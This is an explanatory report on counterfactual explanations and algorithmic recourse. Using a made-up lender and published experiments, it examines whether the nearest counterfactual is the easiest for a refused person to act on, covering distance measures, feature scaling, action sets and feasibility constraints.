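# Counterfactual explanations as actionable recourse: are closer alternatives easier to act on?

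## What counterfactual explanations and recourse are

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a decision-making model would have to differ for the model to give another decision. Researchers use the term mostly for decisions about people. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation names a change in the applicant's circumstances, such as a higher income, that would have led the same model to approve it. Algorithmic recourse (or recourse) is a set of changes or actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Many methods compute a counterfactual explanation and present it as recourse, assuming that whatever would have changed the decision is also something the person can act on.

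The model is usually a classifier, a program that takes a list of facts about a person (the features) and returns one of two answers, here approve or refuse. Each possible applicant corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The model splits that space into an approved region and a refused region, separated by the decision boundary. For a refused applicant, every point in the approved region is a possible counterfactual. There are usually a great many of these, so any method needs a rule for picking one.

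### One sentence, three purposes

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Much of the appeal of this explanation was that it didn't describe the inside of the model. The paper discussed the European Union's data protection law when lawyers were arguing over whether it gave people a right to have automated decisions explained. Explaining a network with millions of internal variables to a layperson is nearly impossible, and companies have trade secrets to protect, but it takes only one sentence to say how the decision depends on the applicant's income.

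Their general definition has the same form. The model returned one score because certain variables had certain values. It would have returned another score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed constant. That last condition matters later, because people who change one thing about their lives tend to change others too.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what could change to get the desired result in future under the current model. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the search for a profile with an average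 predicted grade returned an exam score of 33.5 and a change of race to white. This is worthless as advice but very useful as grounds for a complaint, because it shows that the prediction depends on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part. Similarly, an applicant who learns that income decided the outcome can check whether the bank has the right figure on file, whether or not they could raise their income.

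Recourse is only the third of these jobs. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a person contests to change a past decision and seeks recourse to change a future one. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) start from the two questions a refused applicant is likely to have, why the bank refused and what to do to get the loan next time. They then restate these more exactly as what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. Answering the first question requires only the model, while answering the second requires some knowledge of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. The survey reserves the word "recourse" for cases where the applicant gets an answer to both, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still organises the subject around the same two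 questions.

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that the line between "counterfactual" and "recourse" has blurred, since newer methods for finding counterfactuals already exclude changes that nobody could make. This describes the methods fairly, but they still leave the gap that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point to in *Algorithmic Recourse*, which is that a counterfactual tells people what they need to reach but not how to reach it.

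### An invented lender

A small made-up case will serve throughout. A lender scores each applicant by adding income, half of savings, and four times the number of years in the current job, with money in thousands of dollars. It approves anyone who reaches 70:

income + 0.5 × savings + 4 × years in job ≥ 70

The applicant earns 48, has savings of 12 and has been in the job for 2 years. The score is 48 + 6 + 8 = 62, which is 8 short, so the lender refuses. Three changes to a single feature would each close the gap exactly:

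| Change | New value | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 8 | $56,000 | 8 |
| Savings up by 16 | $28,000 | 8 |
| Tenure up by 2 years | 4 years | 8 |

Combinations also work, such as 4 more in income and 8 more in savings. The decision boundary is the set of profiles that score exactly 70, and each of these changes puts the applicant on it.

The three rows of the table are worth the same to the lender. For the applicant, they mean getting an $8,000 raise, saving $16,000 (a third of a year's gross pay), or adding two more years of tenure. Which change is closest to the applicant's current position depends on how many thousands of dollars we treat as equivalent to a year of tenure, and the scoring rule doesn't determine that. If we compare the bare numbers, tenure needs the smallest change, 2 against 8 and 16. But if the lender recorded tenure in months, the same two years would be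 24, the largest change, even though the lender would approve and refuse exactly the same people.

### The general problem

Most methods in the field solve some version of a single optimisation problem. In the notation of Karimi and colleagues, lightly simplified, it reads:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+\delta) \neq h(x), \quad \delta \in \mathcal{F}, \quad x+\delta \in \mathcal{P}$$

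Here $x$ is the person's present profile, which for the loan applicant is (48, 12, 2), and $\delta$ lists the change to each feature, so the raise is (8, 0, 0). The counterfactual is their sum, $x+\delta$, or (56, 12, 2). The model $h$ stays fixed, and a counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's decision, so that $h(x+\delta) \neq h(x)$. Researchers also report validity as a rate, as *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) does. This rate is the share of people for whom the method's suggestion gets the desired decision.

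In the two remaining conditions, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of permitted end points. The first excludes, for example, lowering someone's age or altering an immutable feature, one that no action can change, such as birthplace. The second typically excludes profiles unlike any in the data. The function $\mathrm{cost}(\delta; x)$ represents how much effort the change takes for a person who starts from $x$, and the method reports the valid, permitted change with the lowest cost. Real effort is hard to measure, so the cost is often a distance between the old profile and the new one. Two common measures are proximity, meaning how small the total change is, and sparsity, meaning how few features change.

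Drop $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{P}$, use a distance for the cost, and what remains is in essence the original problem of Wachter and colleagues, the search for the nearest counterfactual. They wrote it in a form that is convenient for a computer:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

In this version, $x'$ is the counterfactual, $f_w$ is the model with its trained weights $w$, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance. The squared term grows as the model's output gets further from $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that term counts. The procedure solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. This search resembles training, except that it adjusts the input $x'$ instead of the weights.

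*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) notes that the original algorithm contains no feasibility constraints. The algorithm's inventors acknowledged that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one to report, since helpfulness also depends on whether a variable can change and how likely the change is in the real world. They added that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than one.

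A method can bring such considerations back in two ways. It can forbid anything outside the limits, or it can add a penalty to the quantity it minimises, so that it selects an odd or awkward counterfactual only if that one is much closer than the alternatives. According to *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* (Asemota and Hooker, 2024), hard limits are dependable but require somebody to decide which features to restrict and how, while penalties avoid that decision but may lead the search to where no acceptable counterfactual exists. It is easy to write "age cannot fall" as a hard limit, but much harder to write "not too unusual a combination of income and savings" as one.

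### Close, feasible, plausible, easy

Writers on recourse regularly treat one of four properties of a counterfactual as a stand-in for another. A counterfactual is close if the total change is small. It is feasible if the change stays within the stated limits on which features may change, in which direction and by how much. It is plausible if the resulting profile resembles profiles that occur in the data. It is easy if the change takes little effort, time or money for the person who has to make it.

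*A survey of algorithmic recourse* gives a good example of why plausibility and actionability should be kept separate. The United States refuses a visa to a Middle Eastern PhD student who wants to attend a conference. Students from other countries with the same field and academic record probably got visas, so the profile "same student, different birthplace" is plausible, but the student cannot change their birthplace. The opposite also happens when someone takes only permitted steps and ends up with a profile so rare that the model cannot classify it with any confidence.

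Closeness and ease diverge even more readily. A distance is normally the same in both directions, but spending $500 is easier than saving it, as Karimi and colleagues point out in the survey. Ease also varies between people whose recorded features are identical. Asemota and Hooker give the example of education, which people in general can get more of, though a given individual may be unable to. In the loan case, all three single changes could well be feasible and plausible. An applicant whose promotion comes through next month should wait for the raise. Another applicant with the same 48, 12 and 2 may be on a contract that ends in June, and so be unable to spend two more years in the job. Neither fact is among the lender's three features, so a distance computed from those features alone cannot reflect it.

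Papers also use terms differently, especially "feasible". In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) describe a counterfactual in which a person earns a Master's degree without getting older. This is feasible if the only rule is a list of changeable features that includes education. It is also feasible under *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026), where the "feasible region" runs from the lowest to the highest observed value of each feature and a separate rule holds features like age fixed. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) instead require a feasible counterfactual to lie where real profiles are common and to be reachable through a chain of similar profiles. The example may well pass if many people of that age hold a Master's, though the method lets users add rules that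 forbid particular transitions.

Mahajan and colleagues call a counterfactual globally feasible if it respects causal laws. A change that raises someone's education but not their age breaks such a law, because a degree takes years. They also define local feasibility, which covers the individual's own constraints, such as having to stay in one city for family. Afrabandpey and Spranger (2022), in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints*, make the same distinction and link local feasibility to what the user finds desirable.

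Recent papers define feasibility differently. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, define it as meeting both the limits on changeable features and the known causal constraints, and they deliberately exclude plausibility. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, likewise require that the counterfactual be valid and obey rules from domain knowledge, one of which is that more education means a higher age. But they also take plausibility into account by treating profiles far from most others as less likely to be feasible.

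The meaning of "plausible" also varies between sources. Asemota and Hooker use it for changes that respect reality, such as never lowering someone's age, which most others would call feasible. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes plausibility constraints as there "to reflect feasibility". According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), any feasible counterfactual is automatically plausible, which contradicts the survey's example of a person who takes only permitted steps and ends up somewhere implausible. Part of the confusion may come from mathematics, where $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ are both "feasibility" sets, as Karimi and colleagues note in a footnote. Two methods described as giving feasible advice may therefore offer quite different things. From here on, "feasible" has the narrow meaning given above, within the stated limits,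 and sources that use it differently are flagged.

### The question

Views differ on whether the closest alternative that would have changed a decision is also the easiest for a refused person to act on. The simplest view is that it is, because a smaller change takes less effort. Some agree, provided the search excludes changes that nobody can make. Others would give up some closeness for profiles that real people have and that can be reached by gradual steps, or would measure the difficulty of the actions a person takes, including their knock-on effects, instead of the differences between two profiles. Still others hold that only the person concerned can say what is possible and how hard it would be. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes much of this as a progression from nearby counterfactuals to features within a person's control, and then to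 achievable routes and causal validity. Experiments can help settle whether each step gives applicants advice they can better use, and whether an applicant who only just reaches 70 would still get the loan on reapplying.

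## The case for the nearest counterfactual

The most direct argument for reporting the nearest counterfactual is that smaller changes take less effort. In *GAM Coach*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) compare advising a refused loan applicant to raise their annual income by $5,000 with advising them to raise it by $10,000. They judge the first more actionable, and they count closeness to the original profile among the most important measures of whether people can act on a recommendation.

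Writers on medical AI reason the same way. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, gives the example of a patient who wants to avoid hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar). It reasons that a closer counterfactual spares the patient a drastic change, and that one that alters fewer features is less of a burden to keep to. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, define the "feasibility" of a counterfactual as how easily a user could implement it, which this report calls ease. To encourage feasibility, they penalise the total size of the change and the number of features changed. They then score their method on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity. None of these measures anyone's effort, so they assume that small changes are easy.

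Another argument is that small changes make simpler explanations. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which covers automated homes and similar environments, follows a principle of minimal change because people tend to prefer explanations that cite only the main causes. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that people have limited time and attention, so an explanation should point to a few crucial features. This is a good argument that small changes make an explanation easier to understand, but a weaker one that they make it easier to act on, since advice as simple as "Earn £15,000 more" can be hard to follow. The method in *From Facts to Foils* discards changes outside the user's control before ranking the rest by how small they are.

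Another advantage of the nearest counterfactual, whatever the person does with it, is that it contains no unnecessary changes. Suppose a counterfactual changes both income and address, but the lender would still approve the application with the original address. Changing income alone is then enough, and that counterfactual is closer, so the first one wasn't the nearest. In the nearest counterfactual, undoing any one change while keeping the others would bring back the refusal.

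### The closest possible world

Wachter and colleagues express this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Their ideal counterfactual changes the recorded values as little as possible, so it represents a closest world in which the model returns the other score. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* traces the minimum-distance idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who used closeness between worlds to explain what makes a counterfactual sentence true. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment describes the standard view that "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true if q holds in all the closest worlds where p holds.

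The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", which seems true even though a match struck in a room without oxygen would stay unlit. Considering only the nearest worlds in which the speaker strikes the match deals with this difficulty, because those worlds still have oxygen. Loan explanations need a similar restriction, which is easier to state for a model. A model accepts any row of numbers, so "everything else on file stays the same" has an exact meaning.

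However, closeness has a different role in the two settings. Lewis's theory starts from a stated condition, such as a higher income, and uses the closest worlds in which it holds to determine what would follow. The search for a counterfactual explanation starts from the approval and uses closeness to choose which condition to state. Nothing in the theory implies that a closer world takes less effort to bring about. For example, a world in which the applicant was born a day later is very close to this one, but no one can bring it about.

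The theory also leaves open how to measure closeness. According to Kment, philosophers usually take it to depend on how much weight different respects of similarity carry, and he argues against Lewis's choice of weights with a series of counterexamples. Closeness also depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from W. V. Quine: had Caesar been in charge in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The atom bomb sounds right in a conversation about his brutality, and catapults sound right in one about his choice of weapons. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated such measures without reaching a consensus, and they leave the question to later work. However, a program needs a formula for distance before it can search for the nearest counterfactual.

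### How the search works

The loan applicant, who is 8 points short, shows why Wachter and colleagues have to keep raising λ, the weight their formula puts on missing the target. Allow only income to change, by Δ thousand dollars, and divide that change by 16 to get the distance (the reason for 16 comes below). The quantity to minimise is

$$\lambda(\Delta - 8)^2 + \frac{\Delta}{16}, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } \Delta = 8 - \frac{1}{32\lambda}.$$

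With λ at 0.01, the best Δ is 4.875, a raise of $4,875. The search returns a raise too small to get the loan because staying close counts for more than getting approved. With λ at 1, the best raise is $7,969, and as λ grows it approaches the $8,000 the applicant needs.

The problem has no such tidy solution for a neural network. Wachter and colleagues adjusted the profile step by step using Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks. This kind of search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. They therefore ran the search from several random starting profiles and kept the best result, so "nearest" in practice means the nearest that the search found.

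*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) calls stability a major concern for this approach. It compares the objective to the Rosenbrock or "banana" function, a standard test problem whose minimum lies in a narrow curved valley. The best solutions also tend to lie at kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and methods that follow the slope work badly. For linear models, the paper replaces the search with a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

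### Three distances

Most methods use one of a small family of distances. For a list of changes δ, with one entry for each feature, the three most relevant are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } k \text{ with } \delta_k \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_k |\delta_k|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}.$$

L0 counts the features that change, regardless of how much they change, so it measures sparsity. L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes. L2, or Euclidean distance, is the straight-line distance.

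Each of these distance measures implies an assumption about effort. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends L1 by arguing that, if the features are independent, it is reasonable to suppose that total effort is the sum of the efforts for each feature and that each effort grows linearly. A $10,000 raise then takes twice the effort of a $5,000 raise. The same paper defends L0 on the ground that people can often work on only a few things at a time, even if concentrating on those few makes the total change larger. L2 squares each change, so doubling a change quadruples its contribution to the sum. One large change therefore counts for much more than small changes to several features.

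Minimising L2 therefore tends to spread the change across all the features, which makes for poor advice but works well for fooling a classifier. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers who try to fool image classifiers already compute something close to a counterfactual, the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier give it another label. The result usually alters many pixels by amounts that a person can barely see, and it no longer quite resembles a real image. They conclude that whether the solution comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is.

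*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists several more families of distance and reports that the choice significantly affects the results. The direction of the scale also varies, since a higher proximity score means a closer counterfactual in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* but a more distant one in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which counts proximity and sparsity among seven widely used automated metrics.

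### Putting features on one scale

None of these formulas makes sense until dollars and years are in comparable units. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it varies across the data:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \big|\,X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k}\,\big|.$$

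The MAD of a feature is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. If five applicants earn 30, 40, 48, 60 and 80 thousand dollars, the median is 48, the distances from it are 18, 8, 0, 12 and 32, and the MAD is 12. If the top earner makes 200 instead of 80, the MAD is still 12, but the standard deviation rises from about 17 to 63. The MAD was chosen partly because it resists outliers in this way, and partly because it lets a feature that varies widely in the data change by more while the profile still counts as close. It was paired with L1 because L1 tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to communicate.

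Their experiment with law students shows how much the scaling matters. For the black student with an exam score of 28, the search returned a different nearest profile under each of three distances:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original profile) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared L2, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
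| L1, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling, a point on one counts the same as a point on the other and the search concentrates the change on grades. The unscaled search produced a grade average of 8.4 for another student and −1.6 for a third. Race is coded as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned values such as −0.3. The solution was to run the search twice, once with race fixed at each value, and keep the closer result.

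With scaled L1 distance, grade averages did not change for any of the five students in the paper's examples, and each explanation fit on one line. But the examples are a weak test of advice. Two of the students already had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals lowered the exam score, in one case from 48.0 to 32.4. Another student's nearest counterfactual raised the score from 18.3 to 34.9, which shows that even the nearest one can be far away.

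The second demonstration used medical data on women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for the score to be 0.5, keeping each feature within the range seen in the data. For one woman the answer was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, and for another it was 169.5. A third needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These explanations are sparse, changing only one or two of the eight features, but a patient can't set her insulin level directly, and they don't include any steps for reaching it.

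There is one justification for scaled L1 that has nothing to do with effort. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and suggested treating such mistakes as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, in which larger errors are exponentially less likely. If $e_k$ is the error in feature $k$ and $b_k$ is its typical size, then

$$\text{probability of the errors} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_k \frac{|e_k|}{b_k}\Big).$$

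The sum is a scaled L1 distance, so the nearest counterfactual is also the most probable set of errors that could explain a refusal. Someone who wants to contest the decision should first check the entries that this counterfactual changes. This reasoning doesn't apply to recourse, because applicants can't change some facts that a clerk could easily mistype, such as a date of birth.

### The loan applicant's nearest approval

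Suppose that, among the invented lender's past applicants, the MAD is 16 for income, 20 for savings and 5 for years in the job. The three single changes that would secure the loan then have these distances:

- **Income** up by 8: 8 / 16 = 0.5
- **Savings** up by 16: 16 / 20 = 0.8
- **Tenure** up by 2: 2 / 5 = 0.4

Tenure is the closest, so the recommendation is for the applicant to stay in the job for two more years. Scaling removes the problem with units, because recording tenure in months would change 2 / 5 to 24 / 60, which is equal.

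Mixing the changes doesn't help under L1. Each point of the lender's score costs 0.05 if it comes from tenure, 0.0625 from income and 0.1 from savings. These rates stay constant however many points the applicant needs, so it is cheapest to get all eight from tenure. With squares, the first small change in any feature costs almost nothing, and the cheapest route uses all three:

| Distance | Nearest approved profile | Distance from the applicant |
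|---|---|---|
| L0 | Any of the three single changes | 1 |
| L1, scaled | 2 more years in the job | 0.40 |
| L2, scaled | $2,710 more income, $2,120 more savings and 1.06 more years in the job | 0.29 |

L0 can't even separate an $8,000 raise from an $80,000 one, since both change a single feature.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a richer city, so that its applicants' incomes vary more and their MAD rises from 16 to 25. The raise now has a distance of 8 / 25 = 0.32, which is below 0.4, so the method recommends the raise. The recommendation switches once the income MAD passes 20. Only the other applicants have changed, while this applicant's circumstances, the lender's rule and the difficulty of getting an $8,000 raise are the same as before.

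### How far the argument goes

The comparison between a $5,000 and a $10,000 raise is sound, as long as more income never hurts an application. Anyone who gets the larger raise has also met the smaller requirement, so the smaller requirement can't be harder to meet. But it may not be any easier. If the only way to earn more is a promotion worth $10,000, the applicant needs that promotion in either case.

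The reasoning extends to several features. If one counterfactual asks for no more than another on every feature, in the same direction, it should be no harder to achieve:

$$0 \le \delta_k \le \delta'_k \text{ for every } k \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathrm{cost}(\delta; x) \le \mathrm{cost}(\delta'; x).$$

Here δ and δ′ are the two lists of changes. The rule doesn't require a common unit for dollars and years, but it does assume that making one change doesn't make another easier. In practice, it often does. An $8,000 raise today may be harder to get than the same raise after two more years in the job, even though the second option changes more features.

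Even where the rule holds, it doesn't help the applicant choose among points on the decision boundary. It rules out a $12,000 raise when $8,000 would be enough, and it rules out saving an extra $5,000 on top of a sufficient raise. The remaining profiles all score exactly 70 and lower none of the applicant's three figures. Among these, doing less of one thing always means doing more of another, so the rule can't rank any two of them.

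Choosing a point requires an exchange rate between features. Under the first set of MADs, one year in the job counts as much as $3,200 of income or $4,000 of savings. In the richer city, it counts as much as $5,000 of income. Any positive rates would satisfy the rule above, and each of the three single changes is the nearest under some set of rates. The argument from effort therefore works only if the rates reflect how hard the changes are. Wang and colleagues, who use the same scaled L1, say it implies that features that vary a lot across the data are relatively easy for a person to change. Critics object that variation among other people can't show that a feature is easy for any particular person to change.

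For categories such as home ownership, Wang and colleagues set the distance to one minus the share of people in the data who have the new value. If half of past applicants had a mortgage, switching to a mortgage would have a distance of 0.5, and switching to a status that only a tenth of them had would have a distance of 0.9. Other researchers assign a distance of 1 to any switch. Wang and colleagues state that there is no right way to choose a distance function, and their tool lets applicants rate the difficulty of each change.

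Could some more basic principle single out distance? Recent work in logic suggests that the usual requirements don't. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, treat an explanation method as a function from a model and a person to sets of feature values, and state nine axioms that such a function might satisfy. They prove that methods based on distance always satisfy three of them:

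- **Success**: there is always at least one explanation.
- **Novelty**: the explanation contains only values that the person doesn't already have.
- **Weak Validity**: putting those values into the person's profile changes the decision.

They also prove that a method satisfies all three if and only if it returns the top items of what they call a faithful ranking. This is any ordering that puts the sets of new values that change the decision above everything else. Ranking by distance qualifies, as does ranking by the number of features changed. By the same theorem, so would ranking by the applicant's own preferences, or even putting the largest valid change first. (Another of their axioms has the name Feasibility, but it requires an explanation to consist of values the person already has. Distance-based methods all violate it, and this has no bearing on whether anyone can make the change.)

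Wachter and colleagues were more cautious about the nearest counterfactual than many who adopted their method. They conceded that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and called scaled L1 a sensible first choice that others should refine for the task and the person, including the person's capabilities. They warned that a single counterfactual might rest entirely on facts that are correct and that the person can't alter, even when changing another feature would have worked. Hidden dependencies, such as a new career that brings a different income, could also undermine counterfactuals as guides to future behaviour. They said their aim was to show how far one could get with minimal assumptions, and in their conclusion they described the "advice" on getting a better result as limited, putting the word in quotation marks.

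## Restricting the search to changes a person can make

For one of the law students, the nearest counterfactual involved a change of race. One response to such results is to keep the preference for small changes but restrict the search, which could alter any feature. On this view, a method should first exclude changes the person can't make, then recommend the smallest one that remains.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, worked this out in detail for linear classifiers, which, like the invented lender's model, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For each refused person, their program determines whether any permitted change would lead to approval and, if so, which one takes the least effort.

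### The action set

An action, $a$, lists how much each feature changes. The action set, $A(x)$, contains every action that a method may recommend to a person with profile $x$. If the loan applicant can only wait six months, the set has two members: do nothing, (0, 0, 0), and wait, (0, 0, 0.5). The set depends on the person's current profile. Someone without a PhD can earn one, but someone who has a PhD can't give it up.

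This is then the general problem given earlier, with $A(x)$ as the set of permitted changes. Ustun and colleagues don't require the new profile to resemble a real one, though other researchers do.

Ustun and colleagues give each changeable feature a finite menu of changes. The search becomes an integer programme, a type of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $v_{jk}$ be 1 if the program picks the $k$-th change on the menu for feature $j$, and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified notation, the program solves

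$$\min \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} v_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j w_j a_j \ge g, \quad a_j = \sum_k a_{jk} v_{jk}, \quad \sum_k v_{jk} \le 1.$$

Here $c_{jk}$ is the cost of that change, $a_{jk}$ is its size, $w_j$ is the model's weight on the feature, and $g$ is the number of points the person is short, which is 8 for the loan applicant. The last condition allows at most one change per feature. In the experiments, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second per person either to find the lowest-cost action or to prove that there was none. The search by Wachter and colleagues can't prove that no action exists, because it may get stuck and miss one that does.

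The cost still has to come from somewhere. For auditing a model, Ustun and colleagues propose the largest percentile shift:

$$\mathrm{cost}(a; x) = \max_j \big|\,Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j)\,\big|,$$

where $Q_j(v)$ is the share of the population whose value for feature $j$ is $v$ or lower. If the cheapest action costs 0.25, the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, and no permitted action gets by with less. For advice to individuals they propose a sum of logarithms:

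$$\mathrm{cost}(a; x) = \sum_j \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x_j)}{1 - Q_j(x_j + a_j)}.$$

Under this cost function, the same gain in percentile is harder near the top. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a cost of log(0.50/0.45), about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of log(0.10/0.05), about 0.69. (The paper prints the fraction inverted, which would make the cost of an increase negative.)

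Both formulas are still distances that depend on other people's data. By default, they count a one-percentile gain as equally hard for every feature. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that an expert could correct it. If richer applicants arrive, the same $8,000 raise can span fewer percentiles and appear easier, just as it did when the lender opened a branch in a richer city. The action set controls which changes are considered, but those changes are ranked much as before.

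### What the credit data showed

In their first experiment, Ustun and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit card holders to predict who would default on an upcoming payment. They assumed that people could change their spending and payments and could increase their education, but could not change their age, marital status or record of overdue payments. They trained nine models that differed only in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so models with a stronger penalty used fewer features.

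Accuracy barely changed across the nine models, but recourse changed a lot. With the smallest penalties, everyone had a way to get approved. As the penalty grew, the models dropped features that people could change, and some people had no recourse. Among those who still had it, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to one feature, whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggested replacing it with whether the person had defaulted recently, which a person can change by keeping up with payments.

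For one refused person, the program listed five options. The person could make a latest payment of $790 instead of $0, or pay $515 and have two months with a zero balance in the last six instead of one, or have four such months and keep the payment at $0. The other two options combined a payment with one fewer month of low spending. Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset. A person could plausibly do most of what this one lists.

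The second experiment used 150,000 records and a model that predicted financial distress within two years. One version was trained on 112,500 people and another on the same group without its 14,380 members under 35. Each version approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first version and 0.66 under the second. Both versions used the same action set and cost function, so recourse became harder only because the training data differed.

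One of the changes listed for a 28-year-old, however, was to raise the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. The fitted model gave such delays a positive weight of about 0.85, so one more late payment improved the score. The action set allowed this small change because it had no rule against increasing late payments. The change would help the person get the loan, but no sensible adviser would recommend it. Ustun and colleagues warn more generally that a person may get a loan through changes that don't help them repay it. They suggest keeping only actions that are likely to improve repayment as well as the score.

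### Kinds of restriction

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give a table of restrictions with a formula for each. The list below combines their types with two others:

| Restriction | Example | What the search must respect |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | Birthplace stays as it is | The change is 0 |
| One-way feature | A person can gain a PhD but not lose one | The change is 0 or more |
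| Range and step size | A person holds between 0 and 10 accounts | The new value is a whole number in that range |
| Valid category | Nobody is both married and single | Exactly one of the two is true |
| Logical link | Someone without a job works no hours | If employed is "no", weekly hours are 0 |
| Causal link | Two more years of account history make a person two years older | Age rises at least as much as account history |
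| Limit on joint changes | A person can work on only one of several features | At most one feature in the group changes |
| Time limit | Nobody earns a degree in two months | Every change fits before the deadline |

The limit on joint changes comes from Ustun and colleagues. Adding it to their programme takes one line because each feature already has a marker for whether it changes.

The time limit comes from an example by Markou and colleagues, in which a hiring system advises a candidate to get a degree within two months. The table by Kothari and colleagues has no type for deadlines. A causal link increases the applicant's age when account history grows, but it doesn't limit how many years the applicant may have to wait. A simple way to include a deadline is to turn it into a range for each feature, so that an applicant who needs the loan in six months can add at most half a year of tenure.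 But separate ranges don't account for changes that take up the same time. An applicant may be able to fit an evening course or a second job into six months but not both, and ruling out the combination requires a joint limit.

The list of "immutable" features reflects judgements about what is proper to ask of people as well as facts about what they can do. People do get married, but Ustun and colleagues say that a method shouldn't treat marital status as something to act on, and a lender that advised an applicant to marry to get a loan would be overstepping.

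The first three types each restrict a single feature, and the others mostly link features together. Programs handle the first group much more easily. Kothari and colleagues tested Ustun and colleagues' program on three lending datasets, along with DiCE, a widely used program that generates a varied set of counterfactuals for each person. Both programs could enforce rules on single features but not all the rules linking features, so between 2.2% and 57.7% of people refused a loan, depending on the dataset and model, received an action that broke at least one rule.

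The clearest example comes from a linear model that scored 5,842 applications for home equity credit. When the program by Ustun and colleagues enforced only the one-way and whole-number rules, it appeared to find recourse for about 99% of refused applicants. When Kothari and colleagues enforced every rule, 22.2% had no recourse. Enforcing only some of the rules can thus make a model look far more responsive than it is, and people would discover this only when they tried to follow the advice.

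### Who writes the rules

The researchers wrote the rules themselves in these experiments. Kothari and colleagues recommend starting with "inherent constraints", which apply to everybody. A practitioner can find these in a data dictionary, the document that explains what each column of a dataset means. For instance, it will usually show that a count must be a whole number or that two columns describe the same fact.

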